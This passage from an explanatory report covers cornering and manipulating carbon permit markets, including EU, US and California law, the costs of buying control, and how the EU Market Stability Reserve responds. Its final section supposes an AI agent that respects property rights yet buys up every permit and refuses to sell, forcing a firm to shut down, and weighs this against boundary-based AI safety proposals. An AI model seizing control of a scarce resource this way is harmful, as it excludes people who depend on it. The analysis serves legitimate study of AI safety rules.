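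Rafael also owned the business that bought the fish from his boats. Regulators normally compare a boat's report with the buyer's, but he could make the two match. His case shows that a large owner can do harm without raising the price of permits, especially if the owner also controls the records regulators rely on.

In the same year, regulators introduced an ownership cap for the fishery. One owner can hold no more than 5% of the permits and an average of no more than 15.5% of the quota across 15 fish stocks. Because the quota limit is an average, an owner could in theory hold all the quota for two stocks if it held no more than 2.5% of the quota for each of the others. California's separate limits for each future year avoid this problem, since a trader cannot use unused room under one year's limit to hold extra permits for another year.

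### Can holding limits make a market worse?

Saving permits is useful when the cap is falling, but a holding limit can restrict it. In the earlier example with 14 permits this year and 6 next year, firms A and B saved a total of about 3.5 permits. If each firm can save only one, the price is €4 this year and €6 next year, instead of €4.76 and €5.24. The price therefore rises by 50% instead of 10%, and the total abatement cost increases from €47.62 to €48.73.

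William Shobe, Charles Holt and Thaddeus Huetteman found a similar effect in 2014, when they had people trade permits in a laboratory under rules like California's. Tight holding limits greatly reduced saving and left fewer permits available to trade. Participants were less able to even out prices over time, so prices varied more and the market became less efficient. A reserve of extra permits did not seem to solve the problem.

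A limit reduces the number of permits that one trader can hold, but if it discourages saving permits for long enough, it could also reduce the surplus that protects firms from a trader cornering the market.

The main reply is that a real market has far more traders than a laboratory. California limits how many permits each owner can hold, but not how many all owners can save in total. Judging from CARB's January figures, more than 500 traders with no emissions have registered there. If one fund has to sell, others can buy and save the permits, provided they have the money and expect the price to rise. An exemption also lets polluters save more than the basic limit. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against tight limits than against limits in general.

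CARB staff also see an advantage in the forced sales, which they expect to help polluters find permits between 2027 and 2030, when budgets will fall most steeply, and to keep prices steadier. The sales would help if large owners were holding back permits to raise the price. But if they were saving permits for the still lower budgets after 2030, and nobody else saved the permits they sold, the sales would make permits cheaper now and more expensive later. CARB's estimates show how many permits owners may have to sell, but not why they were holding them.

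## When is it illegal to dominate a permit market?

California's holding limit stops most traders from owning more than about 3% of a year's permits, whatever their reasons. The EU and the carbon market of the northeastern United States have no such limit. A buyer there can lawfully build up a large share, so whether it has broken the law depends on how it got the permits and what it does with them.

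Suppose a fund with no emissions openly buys 30% of the permits in circulation, says it expects scarcity, and refuses to sell before the compliance date. The harm depends on how many spare permits there are. In the earlier example, 110 permits existed and firms had to surrender 100. If the fund held 33, everyone else would have 77, which is 23 too few.

The EU market is much looser. According to ESMA, 1,023 million unused permits were in circulation for 2025. A fund with 30% of them would own about 307 million, leaving other owners with about 716 million to spare. A purchase that would corner a tighter market could therefore be only a very large investment in the EU.

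### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014* (2014), usually called the Market Abuse Regulation, bans insider dealing and market manipulation. EU law classes carbon permits as financial instruments, like shares, so the whole regulation applies to the permits themselves as well as to futures. ESMA (2022) explains that this is stricter than the treatment of ordinary commodities such as wheat, for which the regulation fully covers only the derivatives.

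The regulation also applies to auction bids, private trades and conduct outside the EU. It covers omissions as well as actions, so it can apply to a refusal to sell.

Article 12 defines manipulation and gives examples. One is conduct by a person, or by several people working together, "to secure a dominant position over the supply of or demand for" permits. This conduct is manipulation if it directly or indirectly fixes prices or creates other unfair trading conditions, or is likely to do so. A large market share is therefore not manipulation by itself. Article 12 gives no percentage at which a position becomes dominant.

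A regulator doesn't have to prove that the trader meant to fix prices. By contrast, a person who spreads false information is liable under Article 12 only if they knew, or should have known, that it was false. The meaning of "to secure" is still open to some argument. ESMA paraphrases it as actions "aimed at" securing a dominant position, which suggests that the trader must at least have been trying to become dominant. On that reading, a trader might not be liable if it became dominant only because other firms used up their permits faster than it expected.

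A separate EU directive from 2014 requires most member states to make serious manipulation a crime when it is intentional. Regulators can impose fines without proving intent, and the maximum fine for a company must be at least €15 million or 15% of its yearly turnover.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/522* (2016) adds a list of suspicious practices, including the "abusive squeeze", which means using a dominant position to materially distort the prices at which others have to deliver, take delivery or postpone delivery to meet their obligations. Those others seem to include a cement maker that has to buy permits before the deadline. The definition does refer to the trader's purpose, but the listed practices are only indicators of manipulation, and a regulator can rely on Article 12 directly.

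Article 12 also bans conduct that holds a price at an "abnormal or artificial level". An accused trader can defend itself only by showing both that it had legitimate reasons and that it followed a market practice the regulator had formally accepted. An honest belief in scarcity would meet only the first condition. However, ESMA states that a strategy outside the banned categories is not manipulation, even if it is purely a bet on the price.

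The fund's purchases would be lawful in themselves. It could make them secretly, because acting on knowledge of its own plans would not by itself be insider dealing. It also would not have to publish price-sensitive information about plants, as large polluters do, because it has none.

The fund's statement about scarcity is riskier. Someone who owns permits, comments on them in the media and profits from the effect on the price is manipulating the market unless they disclose their interest at the same time. The fund should therefore mention its 307 million permits whenever it predicts a shortage.

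The refusal to sell is the hardest part to judge. As long as other owners have 716 million spare permits, a regulator would struggle to show that the fund was fixing the price. If the fund owned 33 of 110 permits and waited until desperate firms would pay the maximum, the case for manipulation would be strong. If it instead sold to nobody and kept its permits for the following year, the shortage would raise the price of everyone else's permits, but the fund would have named no price. It is unsettled whether that counts as fixing prices "indirectly".

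The regulation exempts member states and the Commission when they deal in permits as part of EU climate policy, so they can reduce supply to raise the price. An environmental group that bought 30% of the permits to retire them would not be exempt. It could argue that it gave up control of the permits by cancelling them, but nobody seems to have tested this argument on such a scale.

### What EU exchanges and auction platforms can do

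EU law does not set position limits for carbon futures. Article 57 of the EU's main financial markets directive requires limits for derivatives on farm products and for other "critical or significant" commodity derivatives. One condition for the second group is an average of at least 300,000 outstanding contracts. Carbon derivatives are exempt because the legislators left them out, not because of their size. Positions in them peaked at 1.82 million contracts in 2025.

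In 2022 ESMA presented position limits on carbon derivatives as an option for the Commission, with arguments for and against.

The EU has instead given exchanges powers over individual traders. These powers were due to apply to carbon derivatives by 29 September 2025, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on amendments to certain technical standards for commodity derivatives* (2024). An exchange can ask a trader why it holds a position, who really owns the position, whether the trader is acting with others and what it owns in the underlying market. It can tell the trader to reduce the position, and can reduce it directly if the trader refuses. It can also require the trader to sell back into the market temporarily, at an agreed price and volume, to soften the effects of a dominant position.

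These powers work best against traders with large futures positions. If the fund had already taken delivery of its permits and moved them to its account in the Union Registry, it might have no futures position left for the exchange to cut.

The auction rules are stricter. Under the EU's 2023 auctioning regulation, the main eligible bidders are polluters, members of their corporate groups, authorised banks and authorised investment firms. A bank can bid for a client only if the client is also eligible to bid. An ordinary investment fund therefore cannot bid, even through a bank, and would have to buy its 30% from other traders.

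If the buyer were an authorised investment firm, the auction platform would have to refuse or suspend it on mere suspicion of market abuse, unless a suspension would make it harder for the authorities to catch the culprit. The platform must also report its suspicion to the national regulator and tell the Commission and ESMA what it is doing about it.

The platform can also limit how much a bidder and its affiliates may bid for, either in one auction or over a year. It must first consult the Commission and take "the utmost account" of its opinion. A "potential discernible risk" of abuse is enough to justify a limit, so the platform could set one before anyone had broken the law.

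National regulators have the strongest powers. According to ESMA, they can inspect premises, demand records, seek to freeze assets, suspend trading and temporarily ban someone from the profession. They can also order a trader to stop a practice they consider abusive, which might be the quickest way to deal with a fund holding out shortly before the deadline.

### American commodities law

In the United States, the Commodity Exchange Act makes it a crime to corner a commodity, manipulate its price, or attempt either. Permits with futures contracts count as commodities, so the ban covers trading in the permits themselves. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, can also bring civil cases and seek a penalty of up to three times the trader's gain.

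Under the traditional test for manipulation, the government has to prove four things:

1. The trader was able to influence the price.
2. The price was artificial, meaning that it did not reflect legitimate supply and demand.
3. The trader caused the artificial price.
4. The trader specifically intended to cause it.

Suppose the fund buys 30% of the permits in the northeastern states' market. If firms are 23 permits short without the fund's permits, the fund can clearly influence the price. It is harder to decide whether the price is artificial. A high price accurately reflects how few permits are for sale, but so few are for sale because the fund is refusing to sell.

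Two grain cases suggest when dominating a permit market might be illegal. In 1971 a federal appeals court upheld a finding of manipulation against Cargill, a grain company. Cargill had held a dominant position in expiring wheat futures when little wheat was available from anyone else. It waited until the last minutes of trading to offer to sell its contracts, at a much higher price, to traders who would otherwise have had to deliver wheat. In 1982 the CFTC cleared the Indiana Farm Bureau, a farmers' cooperative that had held out for a high price on corn futures. The cooperative had not taken control of the corn available for delivery, and the CFTC concluded it was entitled to seek the best price it could get.

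The fund looks more like Cargill because it has removed permits that others need. But Cargill squeezed traders who had promised to deliver wheat, while the polluters owe their permits to the government and have promised the fund nothing. No court seems to have decided whether that difference matters.

Intent would be the fund's best defence. In 2018 a judge rejected the CFTC's case against the trading firm DRW, whose bids had raised the settlement prices of a futures contract. The judge ruled that wanting to influence a price was not enough, and that the CFTC had to show that the firm meant to create an artificial one. If the fund's internal forecasts really predicted scarcity, they would help it. An email about how much desperate power companies would pay would do the opposite. (The test is harder to apply when software makes the decisions.)

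A trader with a plausible public explanation can still be found liable, though. The Hunt brothers, Texas oil heirs who bought enormous amounts of silver in 1979 and 1980, said they were protecting their wealth from inflation, but in 1988 a civil jury found that they had conspired to manipulate the price.

Since 2011 the CFTC has also had a rule against fraud and deception, and violations of it are easier to prove in some ways. The CFTC doesn't need to show that the price was artificial or that the trader had the power to move it, and recklessness is enough. But it does have to show deception. The fund would break this rule if it publicly predicted scarcity while its own analysts expected a glut. Buying openly and giving an honest opinion would not break it, and traders usually have no duty to reveal their plans.

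A purchase can be deceptive. The CFTC accused the food company Kraft of buying $90 million of wheat futures in 2011 to get sellers elsewhere to lower their prices. It alleged that Kraft wanted sellers to expect it to take delivery, but didn't intend to use the wheat. A judge allowed the case to proceed, and Kraft paid $16 million to settle it in 2019. A fund that bought futures only to create a false impression of demand could face a similar charge.

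Federal position limits cover contracts for 25 commodities, including wheat, gold, crude oil and natural gas, but not carbon futures. For those, exchanges have to set either their own limits or levels above which they can question a trader and order it to stop adding to its position. As in Europe, these rules do little about permits that the fund already owns.

### California's own rules

California has its own ban on cornering or trying to corner the permit market. The state's trading rules also ban manipulative devices, fraud and false reports that could affect the price.

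The holding limit and the ban on holding permits for someone else would stop the fund long before it reached 30%. CARB could enforce both rules without proving that the price was artificial or that the fund meant to raise it.

The ban on corners still matters for traders who stay within their limits, since even a small holding can be enough to corner the market when there are hardly any spare permits. It also covers polluters, whose exemptions from those limits let them hold far more than a fund can.

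Penalties come from the state's air-pollution law, which sets a maximum for each day of a violation. Before adjustments for inflation, that maximum ranges from $25,000 for negligence to $75,000 for a deliberate violation. If CARB counted one deliberate violation a day for 100 days, the maximum fine would be $7.5 million. The scheme that Borenstein and colleagues described in 2014 could have earned about $500 million, so a federal penalty based on the trader's gain would be a much stronger deterrent. CARB can also restrict or close a trader's account.

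In 2011, before California's permit market opened, Cutter and colleagues judged the proposed penalties for manipulation strong enough and thought serious manipulation unlikely. But they wanted CARB to explain how it would freeze accounts and confiscate permits, and who would bear the burden of proof in a dispute over a trade. Those details would matter if CARB had to act in the last days before a deadline.

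### Competition law

Competition law mainly concerns power over a market, whether or not anyone has deceived other traders. In the United States, section 2 of the Sherman Act bans monopolisation. A company violates this ban if it has monopoly power and gained or kept that power through exclusionary conduct, rather than through a better product, skill or luck.

A 30% share would normally be far too small to count as a monopoly. In a 1945 case against the aluminium company Alcoa, Judge Learned Hand wrote that 90% was enough, 60% or 64% was doubtful, and 33% was certainly not enough.

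The result could change if a court defined the market as only the permits that anyone could buy before the deadline. In the example with 110 permits, other firms own 77 and need them all, so the fund's 33 would be the whole market instead of 30% of it. Even so, American law lets a monopolist charge a high price if it gained its position lawfully, and companies can usually choose whom to sell to. The fund could therefore have a monopoly for a few weeks without breaking section 2.

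An owner would run a much greater legal risk by agreeing with another owner to hold back permits. In 1913 the Supreme Court ruled that a conspiracy to corner cotton could violate the Sherman Act. Two funds that each owned 15% of the permits and agreed to hold them back could face criminal charges, although either fund might lawfully have held back its permits alone.

EU competition law is stricter about how a dominant company behaves. Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows a company to be dominant but bans it from abusing that position. Abuse can include charging unfair prices or restricting supply in a way that harms consumers, and the authorities don't have to prove intent. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

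The fund would probably not be dominant with 30% of a market that has plenty of spare permits. EU courts presume dominance at a 50% share, and the Commission has generally considered dominance unlikely below 40%. As in the United States, the fund's market position would look much stronger if the market were defined to include only permits available before the deadline.

An electricity case suggests how the Commission might approach withholding. The Commission suspected E.ON of keeping power plants idle to raise German wholesale prices. E.ON settled in 2008 by agreeing to sell about 5,000 megawatts of generating capacity, and the Commission made no finding that the company had broken the law. Withholding permits could also raise prices, but the Commission would still have to show that the fund was dominant.

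Competition law may matter more for polluters that use permits against their rivals. In the earlier cement example, A made 60 of the 100 tonnes sold, bought 10 permits from its rivals and left them unused. If those 100 tonnes were the whole market, EU courts would presume that A was dominant in cement, and buying permits only to leave them unused could be an abuse.

An American court might be less receptive. In 2007 the Supreme Court considered a claim that the timber company Weyerhaeuser had bought too many logs to drive out a rival sawmill. The Court required proof that overpaying for logs had led the company to sell its own products at a loss, and that the company was likely to recover the loss later. A sells cement for €110 a tonne, which just covers €80 of production costs and a €30 permit, so a claim against A would fail that test. But A's strategy differs from the one alleged against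 Weyerhaeuser because A profits at once from a higher cement price, so a court might apply a different test.

### Which details would change the answer?

The table applies these laws to different versions of the example. The American column assumes the permits are from the northeastern states' market, because the fund could not lawfully own 30% in California.

| What the fund does | EU | United States |
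|---|---|---|
| Openly buys 30% from willing sellers | Lawful | Lawful |
| Honestly predicts scarcity | Lawful if it discloses its holding | Lawful |
| Spreads a story it knows is false to raise the price | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Agrees with another large owner to hold back permits and raise the price | Unlawful | Unlawful |
| Refuses to sell while others have plenty to spare | Almost certainly lawful | Almost certainly lawful |
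| Creates a shortage, then sells at the highest price it can get | Probably unlawful | Unlawful if it intended an artificial price; the meaning of "artificial" is disputed |
| Creates a shortage but keeps its permits for later years | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| Buys 30% and retires them all | Unsettled | Unsettled |

### Has anyone enforced these laws?

No regulator or court appears to have punished anyone for cornering a permit market or manipulating permit prices through market power. The companies that Hintermann suspected of manipulation in 2005–07 do not seem to have faced a case over their permit holdings. The law was weaker then, because the EU did not class permits for immediate delivery as financial instruments until 2018.

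The closest case concerned the price of electricity, not the price of permits. In 2006 Germany's competition authority objected that RWE was abusing its position by charging industrial customers for the value of permits it had received for free. RWE settled in 2007 by agreeing to auction electricity to these customers.

Other cases have involved fraud. Criminals stole billions of euros in value-added tax around 2009 by trading EU permits across borders, collecting the tax from buyers and disappearing without paying it to the government. In Los Angeles, Anne Sholtz, an economist who had helped design RECLAIM, pleaded guilty to fraud over a deal in its permits. In 2024 the CFTC fined a developer of carbon-credit projects $1 million for reporting false data about how much its projects had cut emissions. The projects produced voluntary credits, which companies buy to support climate claims, rather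 than permits under a cap.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that nobody has manipulated permit prices. Much of the EU's surveillance depends on banks, brokers and exchanges reporting suspicious orders and trades. If a fund bought permits gradually and then refused to sell, it would place no further orders for these firms to report.

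## What would it cost to buy control, and how would the regulator respond?

A buyer in the EU can lawfully acquire a large share of the permits, so the remaining obstacles are the cost and the government's reaction. The cost varies enormously between markets.

### The bill at recent prices

At the end of 2025 the EU had 1,023 million unused permits in circulation. The average price that year was €74, according to ESMA, so buying them all would have cost about €76 billion, even if the buying had not raised the price.

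This would have bought only the market's surplus, the 1,023 million permits that a buyer would have to absorb before anyone else ran short. Firms held roughly another billion in their accounts, because they had until September 2026 to surrender permits for their 2025 emissions. The official count leaves these out because it subtracts all emissions up to 31 December. Even buying the whole surplus might not create a shortage, since firms could also use permits issued in the first nine months of 2026.

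The table compares the EU with two American markets. The California price is an assumed round number. The Los Angeles figures combine the supply of nitrogen oxide permits for 2024 with the average price of 2025 permits.

| What the buyer acquires | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: the surplus | 1,023 million | €74 | €76 billion |
| EU: the surplus and the permits needed for 2025 emissions | about 2,060 million | €74 | about €152 billion |
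| California: half of the 2026 budget | 152 million | $30 | $4.5 billion |
| Los Angeles: one year's permits | 5,292 tons | $12,950 | $69 million |
| Los Angeles: the surplus | 1,034 tons | $12,950 | $13 million |

In California, the holding limit is a bigger obstacle than the cost. Each owner can hold at most 9.452 million permits in 2026, so a buyer would need 17 unaffiliated owners to hold half the budget. If one person secretly directed them all, they would break the ban on holding permits for someone else. The limit shrinks more slowly than the budget, so by 2030 it would take only 15 owners to hold half. Even then, firms could still use any permits they had saved from earlier years, because the permits never expire.

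A single wealthy person could afford to buy control of the Los Angeles permit market. Even at $37,000 a ton, the average 2025 price of 2026 permits, the 5,292 tons would cost about $196 million.

The EU total may be somewhat too high. The official count includes about 37 million permits that governments have cancelled, and it does not subtract most of the permits that airlines used before 2024. *EU ETS review impacts on the market balance* (2026), by the climate think tank Sandbag, estimates that 874 million permits are in circulation, which would cost about €65 billion.

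Buying that many would also take a long time. EU auctions sold about 49 million permits a month in 2025, so a bidder that won every permit would need 21 months to collect 1,023 million. Exchanges handled only about 10 million permits for immediate delivery all year. The buyer would have to rely mostly on futures and private deals, and other traders would probably notice.

The buyer would still own valuable permits, so its cost would be the interest on its money and any fall in the price. Borrowing €76 billion at 4% costs about €3 billion a year. If the price fell from €90 to €64, as it did between January and March 2026, the owner of 1,023 million permits would lose about €27 billion.

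### How the bill grows

Large purchases raise the price, as the example of firms A and B shows. Together they would emit 20 units without a cap, and they own 10 permits in total, worth €5 each. If an outsider buys *n* of the permits, the firms must cut another *n* units between them, so the price rises to €(5 + *n*/2).

How much the outsider pays depends on whether the firms foresee its purchases. If they sell one permit at a time without expecting more purchases, the outsider pays a gradually rising price. If they foresee the whole plan, they charge the final price for every permit.

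| Permits bought | Final price | Bill at a steady €5 | Bill if the firms are unaware | Bill if the firms foresee the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | €6 | €10 | €11 | €12 |
| 4 | €7 | €20 | €24 | €28 |
| 6 | €8 | €30 | €39 | €48 |
| 8 | €9 | €40 | €56 | €72 |
| 10 | €10 | €50 | €75 | €100 |

Buying everything therefore costs 50% to 100% more than it would at the opening price. If the EU price rose by the same proportion, the €76 billion would become €114 billion to €151 billion. The cost could be much higher, because some firms have no practical way to cut their last emissions. In Hahn's simulation of Los Angeles, such firms helped push the price up more than fivefold.

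Controlling a shortage at one deadline costs less than buying every permit, because the buyer needs only slightly more than the surplus. In the earlier example, the trader cornered a market of 110 permits by buying 20 for €600, while all 110 would have cost €3,300 at the same price. In Los Angeles, the surplus in 2024 was about a fifth of the supply. Buying only what is needed to create a shortage saves less in the EU, where the surplus is about as large as a year's emissions.

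### How the EU's reserve works

The EU's main tool for adjusting supply is the Market Stability Reserve, which began operating in 2019 to remove a long-standing surplus. The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) sets out how it works:

1. The Commission adds up the permits issued since 2008, leaves out those in the reserve, and subtracts all emissions and most cancelled permits. The result is the number in circulation on 31 December.
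2. If the number is above 1,096 million, governments withhold 24% of it from auctions. If it is between 833 million and 1,096 million, they withhold the excess over 833 million.
3. If the number is between 400 million and 833 million, nothing happens. If it is below 400 million, the reserve releases 100 million permits for auction.
4. Governments spread the change over 12 months, starting in September.
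5. On 1 January, any permits in the reserve above a set threshold, which has been 400 million, become invalid.

The surplus was 1,023.5 million permits in 2025, which is why governments are withholding 190 million permits over the year from September 2026, 85 million fewer than the year before. Carbon Pulse's *EU's Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reported that the surplus had dropped below the upper threshold for the first time.

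The calculation does not depend on who owns the permits. Suppose a fund buys 700 million of the 1,023 million and refuses to sell. Everyone else has only 323 million to spare. If that were the official number, the reserve would release 100 million permits. But the official number still includes the fund's permits, so governments withhold 190 million instead.

The reserve can even add to the shortage when a high price reduces emissions. If firms emit 50 million tonnes less, the number of permits in circulation rises to about 1,073 million, and governments withhold 240 million permits instead of 190 million. Above 1,096 million, governments withhold another 24 million for each extra 100 million in circulation.

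The reserve also responds slowly. If the fund built up its hoard in January 2026, the extra permits would first appear in the count for 31 December 2026, which the Commission would publish in mid-2027. Auctions would not change until September 2027.

### The 2026 changes to the reserve

By April 2026 the EU had cancelled 3.2 billion permits from the reserve, according to the European Parliament's *Market stability reserve for the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)* (2026). The Commission proposed ending these cancellations, which would have given the reserve more permits to release when they became scarce in the 2030s. National governments and the Parliament compromised on 20 October. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026) reports that cancellation will continue, but only above 700 million permits.

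The Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, according to Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*. The Council, which represents national governments, had promised to endorse the text. The new threshold takes effect three days after official publication.

Based on the Commission's figures, the reserve should contain about 647 million permits at the end of 2026. Under the old threshold, 247 million of them would become invalid on 1 January 2027, but none would under the new one. The reserve should reach about 774 million by the end of August 2027, so cancellation would probably resume in January 2028.

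A hoard that leads governments to withhold extra permits will therefore reduce total emissions only if the reserve holds more than 700 million permits. Below that level, the withheld permits stay in the reserve and may return to the market later.

In July the Commission proposed further changes, which ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) describes. From 2028 the 24% rate would fall to 12%, and the upper threshold would drop to 947 million. Governments would then withhold fewer permits in response to a large hoard. But when between 833 million and 947 million permits were in circulation, they would still withhold one more permit for each extra one in circulation. The count of permits in circulation would also fall by about 173 million to account for past aviation emissions. From 2029 all the thresholds would fall by 4% a year as the market shrank. The rules would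 still treat a hoarder's permits the same as anyone else's.

### Emergency sales and extra auctions

A regulator can also release permits when the price gets too high. A 2022 agreement on EU law, reported by S&P Global, provides for an automatic release of 75 million permits if the price stays for six months above 2.4 times its average for the preceding two years. Permits averaged €65 in 2024 and €74 in 2025, which would put the trigger at about €167.

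A hoarder could more than double the price without reaching that level. A corner lasting a few weeks before a deadline would not trigger the release. Even if the release happened, it would add only 75 million permits, about 7% of the number in circulation.

The EU's second carbon market, which will cover road transport and buildings from 2028, has a lower trigger. In October 2026, ministers approved doubling the number of permits released when the price passes €45, from 20 million to 40 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch* (2026). The €45 is in 2020 prices, so the actual trigger will be higher.

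Officials could do more if they changed the law. Sandbag counts 400 million permits in the Market Stability Reserve, 486 million set aside for new plants, 117 million left over from earlier years and 25 million in a fund for Greece. That is about 1,028 million permits outside circulation, slightly more than the official surplus. A buyer trying to keep control might have to buy those too, for another €76 billion at 2025 prices. Officials have promised some of them for other purposes, but in an emergency they could sell permits now and replace them from later years' supply.

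An extra auction only helps if the permits reach firms that need them. If the hoarder bought them all, the auction would raise money for governments but the shortage would remain. The regulator could prevent this by selling only to polluters or by limiting how many permits one bidder can buy. A hard price ceiling, like the one California's 2017 law requires, deals with the problem more directly because any firm short of permits can buy them from the regulator at the ceiling price.

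### Suspending trading or the obligation to surrender permits

Suspending trading could make a shortage worse. A cement maker that is 10,000 permits short before the deadline could not buy them, even from traders willing to sell at a reasonable price. A trading halt therefore has to come with a later deadline, permits from the regulator, or some other way to comply.

Suspending the obligation would hurt the hoarder much more. In the example of the trader with 20 of 110 permits, the other firms are 10 short and will pay up to €90 for each permit. If the government lets them cover this year's emissions a year later, they no longer have to buy before the deadline. The trader's permits keep only their value for later years.

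Officials in Los Angeles did something similar in 2001, when they let large power plants pay a fee for emissions beyond their permits. Such measures put firms that bought permits early at a disadvantage, and firms may be less careful next time if they expect another rescue.

The threat of suspension alone can lower the price. In 2026 politicians called for weakening or suspending the EU market, and some traders had priced in stronger action than the Commission proposed that April, according to Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices*. A speech might force a hoarder who bought permits with borrowed money to sell long before any law changed.

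### Buying permits to retire them

Very few buyers have cancelled permits in the EU. Between 2013 and 2025, charities, companies, private individuals and other holders cancelled 739,044 permits. Firms emitted 19.6 billion tonnes in that time, so this was about one permit for every 26,000 they needed. At €74 each, the cancelled permits would be worth about €55 million, and they would cover a little over six hours of emissions at the 2025 rate.

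Governments can do this on a larger scale. Germany cancelled 514,000 permits that it would otherwise have auctioned, to account for plants that closed in 2023.

Retiring permits may not reduce total supply, because the Market Stability Reserve adjusts to the number in circulation. Suppose a charity buys 1,000 permits from a steelmaker that was saving them for 2035, and cancels them at once. Emissions don't change this year, but the number of permits in circulation falls by 1,000. If that number is still between 833 million and 1,096 million, governments withhold 1,000 fewer permits from the next auctions. If the reserve would otherwise have cancelled those 1,000, the charity has spent €74,000 without reducing total supply.

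In 2019, the economists Reyer Gerlagh and Roweno Heijmans proposed a way around this, which they called "buy, bank, burn". The charity would keep its 1,000 permits while the reserve is absorbing the surplus, and cancel them only after it has stopped. While the charity holds the permits, they count as surplus, so governments keep withholding as many as before. If the charity cancels them when, say, 600 million are in circulation, the cancellation does not change how many permits the reserve takes in or releases, and the 1,000 permits are permanently removed.

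The charity might prevent more than one tonne of emissions per permit. Its purchases, like a hoarder's, could raise the price and lead governments to withhold extra permits, which the reserve may later cancel. An outsider could not tell the charity's account from a hoarder's until the charity cancelled its permits.

The argument depends on rules that keep changing. With the new 700 million threshold, some of the extra permits may stay in the reserve and return to the market later. Under the July proposal, whenever the number of permits in circulation was between 300 million and 400 million, the reserve would release exactly enough to bring it up to 400 million. If a charity cancelled 1,000 permits while the number was in that range, the reserve would release 1,000 more.

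The EU has avoided this problem for some government cancellations. Between 2021 and 2030, certain countries can cancel up to 100 million permits in total to help meet their national climate targets. The Commission still counts those permits as in circulation, so governments do not auction more to replace them. The Commission could treat private cancellations the same way, which would remove the reason to wait.

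Herweg and Schmidt, in *How to Regulate Carbon Emissions with Climate-Conscious Consumers*, are more pessimistic about private efforts. In their model, emissions rise when consumers can buy and delete permits. They also find that cap-and-trade discourages voluntary cuts in emissions, while a carbon tax complements them. When a household flies less under a fixed cap, it frees permits for someone else to use, which does not happen under a tax.

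Cancelling permits on a huge scale would provoke a stronger response than hoarding them. If the fund with 700 million permits cancelled them all, the number in circulation would fall to about 323 million. Governments would then release 100 million permits over the following year instead of withholding 190 million, a difference of 290 million.

### How long could control last?

A buyer who owned every permit still couldn't stop the government from issuing more. Owners also have weaker rights to permits than to land or gold. Under the US Clean Air Act, a sulphur permit is not a property right, and the government can limit or end it. American power companies had saved millions of these permits, but after court rulings and new pollution rules, the permits were nearly worthless by 2012.

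The July 2026 proposal shows how much a long-term hoarder's profits depend on politics. Under the existing rules, the EU would stop issuing new permits in around 2039. Under the proposal, it would keep issuing them into the 2040s, according to the European Commission's *Questions and answers on the EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) review* (2026). The cap now falls each year by 4.3% of a fixed baseline, rising to 4.4% from 2028. The proposal would reduce this to 3.7% from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036. A fund that had bought permits to sell when new supply ended would have to wait longer and might get a lower price.

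Governments may hesitate to loosen a cap in response to hoarding unless they can take the extra permits out of later years' supply. But a foreign fund that is visibly raising cement and electricity prices would be easy to blame, and it would give governments that already want a looser cap a popular reason to demand one.

How long a buyer could keep control therefore depends on how fast officials can act. In Los Angeles, the regulator issued its emergency orders more than seven months after permit prices jumped. In the EU, the Parliament took almost eight months to approve the one change to the Market Stability Reserve that the Commission had proposed as a quick measure. A buyer who cornered the market in the last weeks before 30 September could be finished before new legislation arrived, but one who planned to hoard permits for several years would have to keep control through more than one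 revision of the rules.

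## Could an AI agent lawfully buy control?

People ran the funds, polluters and charities in these examples, but an AI agent, software that pursues a goal over many steps without a person approving each one, could also trade permits. Some AI safety researchers hope to make AI safe by having it respect other people's boundaries, which gives them a particular reason to ask whether an agent could buy up a capped resource.

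### Boundaries and the air

The AI researcher Andrew Critch set out the idea in a series of posts in 2022, which *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* lists. He divides the world into a person's inside, the passive boundary through which the world affects them (such as eyes and ears), the active boundary through which they affect the world (such as hands and voice), and the environment. The boundary is intact if the environment influences the inside only through the passive boundary. Critch measures leaks with mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing tells you about another:

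leak = *I*(inside and active boundary next; environment now | inside and both boundaries now).

The leak is zero if knowing more about a person's surroundings doesn't help you predict what happens inside them next, given that you already know the present state of the person and their senses. Stabbing someone causes a leak, while talking to them doesn't.

David Dalrymple, an AI researcher known as davidad, wants to build safety rules on this idea. In a 2023 comment quoted in *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality*, he said his favourite goal for AI was to "defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings". *Safety First* explains that this approach is attractive because, if safety requires only that an AI avoid catastrophic harm, nobody has to write down all of human values first.

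This approach is hard to apply to air. In the exchange *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad agrees that boundaries are not enough and that goals such as "clean air" and "clean water" probably need separate rules. A reader of the exchange asks whether the carbon dioxide in one person's breath violates another person's boundary, and suggests that property rights could also serve as boundaries, though law and custom would have to decide where they lie.

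A permit market draws such lines for the air, so an AI could follow a clear rule of never emitting without a permit and never taking a permit without its owner's consent. But an agent could respect everyone's property and still buy all 10 permits in the example of firms A and B from willing sellers. If it then refused to sell any to B, B would have to shut down. Critch's measure would record no leak, because B would learn of the refusal by reading a message.

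Besides preventing harm and protecting autonomy, davidad would like to stop AI from excluding humans from cooperation, which is roughly what the refusal to sell does to B. He calls this the most ambitious of the three aims and says he has not thought much about how boundaries would achieve it. A limit on how much of a capped resource one agent may hold would be a more direct remedy, but it would have to be added to a rule about respecting property.

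### Can software own a permit?

Software cannot own a permit in its own name in the United States because the law does not treat AI systems as persons with rights and duties, as AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) explains. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have banned AI personhood, and since 2022 legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to ban it.

Tennessee's ban is the most recent. It excludes AI from the legal definition of a "natural person" and passed the state's Senate by 26 votes to 6 and its House by 93 to 2, according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) reports that Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026.

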